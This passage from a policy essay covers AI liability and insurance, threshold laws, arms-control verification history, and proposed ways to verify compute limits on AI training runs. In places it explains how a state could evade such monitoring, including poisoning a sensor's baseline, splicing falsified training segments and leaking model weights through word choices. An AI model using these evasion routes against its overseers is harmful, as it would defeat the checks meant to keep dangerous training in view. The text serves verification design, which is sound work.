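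The largest disasters pose a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion and Heron has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but Larkfield's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Larkfield would therefore reject a $300 million protection that eliminated the risk, even though it is worth buying for society as a whole.

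Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. An insurer would charge Larkfield for the risk in advance, and could refuse cover unless an auditor confirmed that the weights were secure. A higher premium could then deter the company from a dangerous decision before any harm occurred. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. They also limit what they will pay. American law has long required nuclear plant operators to carry liability cover, but it caps the total the operators owe, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.

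Liability and insurance therefore work best for harms large enough to hurt a company but too small to bankrupt it. If a model could cause a catastrophe, the law has to block its release.

### Obsolete rules, small firms and companies that leave

A common objection is that any law will soon be out of date. Compute thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year starting in 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office can add reporting rules without waiting for a new law. The EU's state-of-the-art requirement adapts most easily, because it becomes stricter whenever safety methods improve. That flexibility makes companies' obligations less certain, but the tradeoff is reasonable because the rule could otherwise be obsolete within a year or two.

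The concern about small firms applies less to these laws than to AI regulation in general. In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to write a framework. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about any model over 10^26 FLOP. The EU Code lets smaller companies file simpler reports.

But the exemption also creates a gap. A well-funded start-up could train a model as dangerous as Heron before selling anything and have no duty to set a threshold. New York's original law had a better test. It defined large developers by computing power, which was more likely to cover such a company, and anyone who can afford a training run that large can also afford to write a safety plan.

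Moving abroad would do little to help a company avoid the rules, because the RAISE Act applies to models that operate in New York wherever their developer is based, and the EU's rules apply to models on its market. If Larkfield moved its headquarters, it would still have to comply or give up its customers in those markets. Losing $10 billion a year in European sales would cost far more than testing a model and writing reports. A company might still launch its best model later in Europe, which would harm European users but also protect them while the company fixed early problems.

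A four-month halt would cost a company more than paperwork does, so the company would be more tempted to leave. Larkfield could train Heron in a country without such a law, use it there for research, and sell only a weaker model in Europe. A foreign rival that never sought European or American customers could ignore all three laws from the start.

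## How arms-control treaties are verified

When a foreign developer has no American or European customers to lose, only its own government can stop it. If that government promises to do so in return for a halt elsewhere, the other side will want proof. States have checked one another's promises about weapons for more than fifty years, mostly in nuclear arms control.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

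Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them. These countries accept safeguards, which are inspections and other checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty allows civilian nuclear power, which uses much of the same material and equipment as a weapons programme. The agency tracks uranium and plutonium because getting enough of them in the right form is the hardest part of making a bomb.

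Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the checks fit together:

1. The state sends the agency a declaration, its own formal account of its nuclear sites, their layout and the material in them.
2. Each operator keeps a ledger of the material it receives, uses, ships and has in stock.
3. Inspectors compare the buildings with the plans, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory.
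4. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. If nobody has, the last count still holds.
5. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation and can measure again.

Even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

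The inspectors' schedule depends on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could use it. In its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components |
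|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors should notice a theft within the detection time, which roughly matches the time in the last column. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. Baker reports that routine inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

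Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium as oxide, and the state wants 8 kg for a bomb. It could empty four cans and refill them with something harmless. Inspectors who run a quick radiation check on 87 random cans have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. The state could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans, a loss too small for the quick check to detect. But half the cans would then be short, so inspectors who precisely measure four random cans have a 94 percent chance of picking at least one short can. Inspectors therefore check many cans roughly and a few precisely. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection.

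If inspectors come once a month and the state empties the cans the day after a visit, it could have finished components before they return. The agency adds visits at random times to make this riskier for the state. Its estimates of how long the state would need are also cautious, because they assume that every other part of the bomb is already built and leave out the time for transport and final assembly. But the detection time covers only noticing the theft, and other governments would still have to respond.

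### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

These checks test whether a declaration is correct. Inspectors must also check whether it is complete by looking for undeclared sites. For its first two decades, the safeguards system under the 1968 treaty was barely equipped to do this.

Iraq exploited the gap by declaring some nuclear sites, letting inspectors visit them, and running a secret weapons programme partly in neighbouring buildings. The outside world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to experts Baker cites, the gap existed because the system's negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, thought that most countries could not build them, and believed that governments would never accept a wider search.

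After Iraq, the agency began using powers it already had, such as the power to wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. It also wrote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have since adopted. The protocol requires states to also declare places such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and it lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice.

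Baker found no known case of a state building a secret plant for nuclear material while under the protocol, although inspectors did detect undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because hardly any state has tested the system. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. In 2021 it had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

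Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating, but the international response failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Soon after inspections began in 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 after years of negotiation, and tested a bomb in 2006. The case helped persuade governments to strengthen inspections, although inspections cannot stop a state that is willing to be caught.

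The full system also does not apply to the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the agency drew conclusions only about "selected facilities", under voluntary agreements. China and the United States lead the world in AI, so an AI agreement between them would more closely resemble the treaties between nuclear rivals.

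### Four designs

Rival states have settled on very different ways of checking each other:

| Agreement | What it limits | How members check |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | American and Soviet long-range missiles | Satellites, which neither side may obstruct |
| INF (1987), START (1991) and New START (2010) | Types or numbers of missiles and other nuclear forces | Exchanges of data, on-site inspections and satellites |
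| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | All chemical weapons | Routine inspections of declared sites, and challenge inspections of any site |
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | All biological weapons | No inspection system |

The Soviet Union rejected inspections under SALT I because it feared espionage. Each side instead monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Later treaties prohibited both sides from jamming satellites or covering mobile missiles with nets, and sometimes required them to open a roof so that satellites could photograph the inside. Satellite monitoring costs little and lets no foreigner onto a base, but it detects only what is visible from above.

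The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many of these missiles sat on vehicles that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. Under INF and the START treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were and allowed a limited number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty. Inspectors mostly counted items and measured them with tape measures. Teams of 30 also lived outside a few missile factories and checked large objects that came out. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on an opened missile, but a soft cover hid the warheads' shape.

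Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that INF banned. INF's inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects, whether or not the other state has declared it. The accused state cannot refuse, although it can shield unrelated secrets. The convention's executive council can block the request by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because doing so is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return. This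 explanation is more likely than successful deterrence, because Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 and members still relied on other kinds of investigation.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

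This failure led to much less change than the one in Iraq. American and British experts visited some Russian sites in the 1990s, but the visits soon stopped. Talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching countries that cheated.

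Even New START, the best of these systems, has now lapsed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the Biden administration extended the treaty by five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the right to inspect, the duty to exchange data and the promise not to obstruct satellites. The United States and Russia must now judge each other's nuclear forces mainly through their own intelligence.

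### When an inspection reveals too much

Inspections cost almost nothing compared with an arms race, so it is odd that states so rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is what else an inspector might see. Inspections must be thorough enough that a cheat would probably be caught. They must also reveal so little that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement is possible only if

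lowest detection chance that deters cheating ≤ highest detection chance the inspected state can safely allow.

Suppose a state will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Satellites alone provide a 30 percent chance. Adding visits to missile factories would raise it to 65 percent, and free access to every base would raise it to 95 percent but show an enemy what to bomb. If the state can safely allow inspections that raise the chance to as much as 70 percent, factory visits make a deal possible. If the factories hold vital secrets and the safe maximum is 50 percent, no deal will work, even if both sides would be better off with one.

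In their model, distrust alone does not prevent arms control. If inspections reveal nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can allow more inspection until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

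The INF talks show how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections expose. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed on a much narrower system. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design.

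An independent inspector can also help if it reports only whether a state has complied. Baker cites the IAEA's 1998 statement that no government had complained of a leak of its safeguards information. The Iraqi case shows how quickly a state will stop cooperating if it thinks its enemies have infiltrated the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off matters, but it may not always be the main cause. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also lead adversaries to make agreements.

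### Technologies with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. They studied 24 kinds of weapon and the attempts to limit them, and rated each technology on how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

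| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from outside or by restricted visits |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: close inspection is necessary but acceptable | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: the "dead zone" |

Nuclear inspections are acceptable partly because a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The study found only one agreement in the "dead zone", where inspections are necessary but could expose other military secrets. That agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody can verify compliance with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a mixed case. Few military units handle chemical weapons, but chemical factories are widespread, and companies pressed for limits on inspections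 to protect trade secrets.

A technology's place in the table can also change. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles themselves. Analysts could tell them apart from space rockets once the missiles had moved into underground silos, because the rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both explanations are plausible. The first suggests that states could build better sensors, and the second that they could make the activity they want to limit look different from other activities. Later missile treaties deliberately made weapons easier to tell apart by requiring distinctive features and allowing some weapons only in certain places.

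Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because a military AI system may look just like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and because the same technology will be used throughout the economy and in every branch of the armed forces. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done, which would defeat the purpose of a safety threshold.

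### How AI compares

Some features of AI make verification easier than this suggests, and others make it harder:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Thousands of specialised chips, from very few manufacturers |
| Visible sites | Reactors and enrichment plants; a test shakes the ground | Large data centres, but their work is invisible from outside |
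| Civilian use | Mainly electricity | Much of the economy, often on the same chips |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a finished model |
| Speed of change | The physics stays the same | Better methods keep reducing the computation a given ability needs |
| Forbidden object | A bomb, or a missile of a certain range | A level of ability that testers have to measure |

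Chips are the strongest similarity between verifying AI agreements and verifying nuclear ones. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track them from factory to data centre, as they track uranium. But chips leave no trace of what they have computed, while centrifuges release particles that inspectors can detect years later.

The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but if someone copies Heron's weights, Larkfield still has the original and nothing is missing from the accounts. An agreement therefore has to provide for detecting a dangerous model during training or guarding its weights very closely afterwards.

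Compute thresholds would go out of date in a treaty as they do in law, and the sites that inspectors must find would get smaller. Suppose two states ban training runs above 1,000 units of computation, and better methods halve the amount needed for the same ability each year. After three years, 125 units would be enough, and a data centre one-eighth the size could train a model that the ban was meant to prevent. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has used the same figure of 8 kg for decades, though some critics think it is several times too high.

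The last row raises the same problem as the disputes over testing. An INF inspector could identify a banned missile with a tape measure, but no simple instrument can show whether Heron is able to break into "well-protected systems".

### Does the comparison mislead?

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is cautiously optimistic about one kind of agreement, a set of rules for training models on very large numbers of specialised chips. He goes through the likely objections and finds that states have accepted similar burdens before:

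- Governments may not want to disclose their data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were.
- They may fear inspectors near valuable secrets, but they have let rivals stand beside covered warheads.
- They may object to the cost, but his rough estimates put inspections at or below the cost of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.
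- They may lack precedents, but nuclear inspections also began small, with research reactors, and expanded over several decades.

His optimism depends on engineers finding a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing the data and models on them, and on governments setting up a modest first system that they can strengthen quickly later.

The first condition assumes that much of the problem is already solved. A method that reveals only whether a state has complied would remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but no such method was ready when Baker wrote. Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described several possible ways to check large-scale computing, but warned that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker also shows that states coped with each difficulty in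 at least one treaty, but does not show that any treaty faced all of them together. A data centre may hold company secrets, private data and military work in the same building, so inspecting it would risk exposing more sensitive information than inspecting a power station.

Sceptics can add that nuclear arms control had advantages AI lacks. Governments had seen Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis before they accepted inspections, whereas some of the most serious dangers of AI are still forecasts. Governments also had time to learn from failure. Iraq's programme came to light two decades after the safeguards system began, and the Additional Protocol followed six years later. If AI keeps advancing at its present speed, governments would probably learn of a similar failure in an AI treaty too late.

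The case for the dead zone is weaker than it looks, at least for large training runs. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, along with the means of making weapons, so they did not test the kind of limit that Baker proposes. They also assume that inspectors must separate military AI from civilian AI, which would be unnecessary if a treaty limited every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when states could have made armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that would have wrecked the economy. A limit on only the largest training runs would do far less economic damage, because companies could keep using and improving smaller models.

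The remaining problem is how much inspectors would see while checking. Rival states have let each other's inspectors onto missile bases to check something as narrow as how many warheads a missile carried. Whether anyone at a site ran more than the permitted amount of training is a similarly narrow question, but an inspector trying to judge whether a model is dangerous would need access to the secrets that each side most wants to protect.

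## Verifying large training runs across borders

Suppose Larkfield's government and a rival state agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Each side has to find out whether a run above that limit is under way in the other's country, without learning how the other builds its models.

### How many chips a run needs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second for NVIDIA's H100 chip. Chips in a large run fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If each manages 40 percent of it, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then over 100 days it performs

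4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chips. Faster chips and better training methods both reduce that number:

| Case | FLOP needed | Useful operations per chip per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for 100 days | 10^26 | 4 × 10^14 | 29,000 |
| H100s for a year | 10^26 | 4 × 10^14 | 7,900 |
| Chips three times as fast, 100 days | 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9,600 |
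| The same faster chips, after better methods have cut the need to a quarter | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2,400 |

The first run uses 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). A state could also finish it in about ten days by using 290,000 H100s, if the chips still worked together as efficiently. Inspectors who visit monthly might then arrive after someone had already copied the finished weights.

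### Four claims and six ways to check them

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a state has to prove:

1. Its chips really did the work it declared.
2. That work was within the limit.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at known sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, the state will build a hidden site, and its chance of being caught is 30 percent.

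Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. The times in the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which estimates how soon related methods could be ready if governments were committed to them.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | What it needs | Time to readiness |
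|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model on the chip | Work on older or hacked chips | New chips with stronger security | At least 2 years, then time to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Work inside a single chip or server; traffic it cannot decrypt | Taps on the links and trusted computers to analyse the data | 2–5 years for tamper-proof devices that monitor chips |
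| Physical sensors | Power, current or heat | Small amounts of hidden work | Sensors on chips or racks, and trusted computers to re-run declared work | 1–3 years for sensors; 1–5 for re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Secrets within a small, loyal group | Safe contact with inspectors | Under a year |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Well-rehearsed lies | Access to employees | Under a year |
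| National intelligence | Messages, spending and human sources | Well-guarded projects | Existing spy agencies | Under a year |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit proposes that an international group monitor these factories and keep a directory of who owns each chip. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and ask to see them, which would also reveal secret sales.

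The directory would have to include chips already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. If there were four million H100s and the directory missed 1 percent of them, the 40,000 unlisted chips would be enough for the run above.

Servers at known locations could also help verify where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. But if someone stole the secret key that identifies the chip, another computer could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought this method would take two to four years to develop.

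Satellites can photograph new data centres and detect their steady heat, but they are unlikely to show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Power use is another clue. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 29,000 H100s would draw about 38 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide could supply more than 10 megawatts. A state could also generate the power off the grid, since a reactor on an aircraft carrier can produce more than 38 megawatts. Computing per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same amount of computing would need only about 9 megawatts after three years.

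Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes chips, but these measures don't show what the chips have been doing. Shavit proposes that each chip save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to explain each fingerprint.

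He calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of a training run within 30 days of its end. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP hidden among ten million H100s, they would have to examine about 6,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses far fewer chips, so they would have to examine 77,000, or 232,000 if the chips were three times as fast. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, even the largest of these numbers would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

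Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because inspectors can't prove a violation with a fingerprint from the permitted part of a run. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to plan for a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The method also needs chips whose built-in software saves the fingerprints and resists tampering, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

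### Repeating part of a training run

The owner has to be able to prove which run a fingerprint came from. Shavit adapts "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues developed in 2021 to let developers show that they had trained a model themselves. It works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the data in the order the model saw it, all the settings, and a copy of the weights at regular intervals.
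2. It gives inspectors a hash of these records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. Inspectors choose segments of the run at random.
4. On a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the chips start from the weights saved at the beginning of a segment and repeat the training.
5. If the result closely matches the weights saved at the end, the segment passes. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

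Inspectors need to repeat only a little of the run. If they re-run a random share f of the segments and the developer has falsified k of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With a 1 percent sample and 300 false segments, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The result depends heavily on how many segments are false:

| False segments | Chance that a 1% sample includes one |
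|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

For a run just under the limit, repeating 1 percent would occupy about 290 H100s for 100 days.

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments inspectors will choose, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of the false segments, the 95 percent would fall to 78. Above all, the formula assumes that the records are complete. If the developer leaves a whole run out of its records, inspectors can re-run every declared segment without finding anything wrong.

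A developer could also cheat by joining segments of different runs and presenting them as one, so that only the joins are false. If there is a single join, checking a 1 percent sample of the segments has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues therefore proposed testing every segment with methods that need little compute, such as checking whether the model has memorized the data it was just trained on. They also proposed that developers shuffle the data in a verifiably random order, which makes a fake much harder to plan. Baker and colleagues note that few experiments have tested these defences. A verifiably random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training.

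A developer might instead declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from verifiably random weights. Developers often build on an existing model, so a practical rule would also have to allow this and count the earlier training towards the limit.

Small differences between computers make it harder to check a computation by re-running it, because inspectors have to allow for some mismatch and a cheat can exploit that allowance. This problem is shrinking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points to software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

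### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Inspectors can detect an unreported run by adding up the time all the chips were available and subtracting the time spent on work they have verified. The operator has complied if too little time is left over for a forbidden run.

Ruling out a large training run requires great precision in a country with many chips. A million H100s provide 365 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 2.9 million of them, or 0.8 percent. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time to rule out such a run.

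Inspectors also have to estimate how long the declared work should have taken. Suppose a developer reports that a permitted run kept its chips busy for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed. If the chips actually ran at 50 percent, they finished in 60 days and were free for undeclared work for the other 40. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's use can range from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak, depending on the task and the software. Inspectors could assume that developers always work efficiently, but then honest developers with slow software would appear to be hiding work.

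### Sensors that recognise training

Training and answering users' questions produce different patterns of power and current in a chip, so measuring these can show which kind of work the chip is doing as well as how hard it is working. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording a chip's normal pattern while inspectors watch it do permitted work, then investigating any later departure from that pattern.

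In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea by clamping a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. The detector learned only from permitted work, either running a model for users or sitting idle. It detected all 188 test episodes in which short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

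Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that detectors built by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari were 97 to 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests. Detection fell to between 43 and 88 percent when training was disguised in some ways the detectors had not learned from, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 percent with a second test.

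Kimpson's detector can fail without anyone noticing. When he added 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 recordings of permitted work that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors therefore have to be certain that no training is happening while they record the normal pattern.

He also used one chip and a small model, and his simulated cheater did not adapt its disguises to the detector. If 29,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 3,300 an hour. Inspectors could reduce that number by responding only when many chips raised alarms together, as would happen in a large run. The sensors cannot distinguish one forbidden run from many small permitted ones, so they would be most useful at sites that declare no training.

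### Limiting and watching the links

Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a trained model to answer questions mostly send out text. A treaty could therefore allow fast links only within small groups, of 128 chips for example, and restrict what each group exchanges with the outside.

Suppose, as Cankaya and colleagues do, that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and sends each one in a 200-byte packet. A group of 128 chips then needs to send about 51 megabytes a second. If the group were training a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, it would have to share two terabytes of corrections after every step. At 51 megabytes a second, that takes almost 11 hours, so the group could complete only about 220 steps in 100 days, while large runs take thousands or even millions.

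Scher and Thiergart rate these limits as highly feasible within a year because they require only ordinary network equipment, cameras and inspections. Inspectors don't have to see any code. But the limits would interfere with permitted uses such as generating video, and better methods for training across slow links would weaken them. If developers could compress the corrections a hundredfold, the same group could complete 22,000 steps.

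Inspectors could also record the data sent over the links. Links between individual chips are so fast, and so tightly built into proprietary hardware, that manufacturers would have to redesign them to add taps. Links between servers are easier to tap, but a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only samples.

Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world instead. Their device would hash all data entering or leaving and send inspectors only the hashes. The data centre would keep the original data, so inspectors could later demand any part of it for checking in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

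The device has not yet been built. A demonstration model is expected to require a small team of engineers for a few months and a modest hardware budget. A cheat could hide information in the AI's answers by choosing between almost equally likely words. In the worst case considered, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the AI's calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of the freedom to choose between words. The design also depends on the site having no secret antenna or cable, and it does not directly prevent a state from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building.

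### Chips that report on themselves

Security features inside a chip could give inspectors the clearest view of a training run. The chip would run only approved control software, which could sign a certificate of the code and data used to produce a model. More ambitious designs would prevent the chip from running forbidden work.

Some current chips have simple versions of these features, but they probably would not withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the relevant security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

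A cheaper option is to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip and enclose both in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a basic version, which proves a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The two states would still need to convince each other that the box contained no spying device or hidden off switch.

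### People who would know

A secret run also needs people to build the site, maintain the chips and write the code. Public papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. If 300 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent (1 − 0.99^300).

In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and tell each one very little. If only 30 people understood what was happening, the chance that at least one would report it would fall to 26 percent. That chance will keep falling as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

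Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors run an office near each large developer and require many employees to visit it regularly, so that someone with something to report would not stand out by going there. States would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, to protect trade secrets. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's consent, but making an accusation could expose their sources.

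### What states could use now

The two reports give different weight to methods that already exist. Baker and colleagues treat satellites, cameras and searches for hidden sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Scher and Thiergart make inspection the basis of any agreement needed soon, since more access can often make up for missing technology. Their approach is more useful for a first agreement, because governments could start with inspection while engineers develop the other layers of verification.

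An agreement on large training runs could require states to register their AI chips and move most of them to a few monitored sites. Inspectors would count the chips, limit the links between them and interview employees. During a dispute, a state could unplug its chips, and inspectors could confirm this from the site's power use. These measures would make it hard to cheat at a declared data centre, but would give much weaker assurance about hidden sites.

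Most of the stronger methods still need years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies power monitoring, physical inspection and trade data as usable now, but lists on-chip FLOP counters, proof-of-training methods and hardware off switches as still in research and development. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024 and assumed strong political support, so time alone will not make the methods ready. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one major family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million the next year for hardware methods more broadly.

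### Scattered chips and shrinking runs

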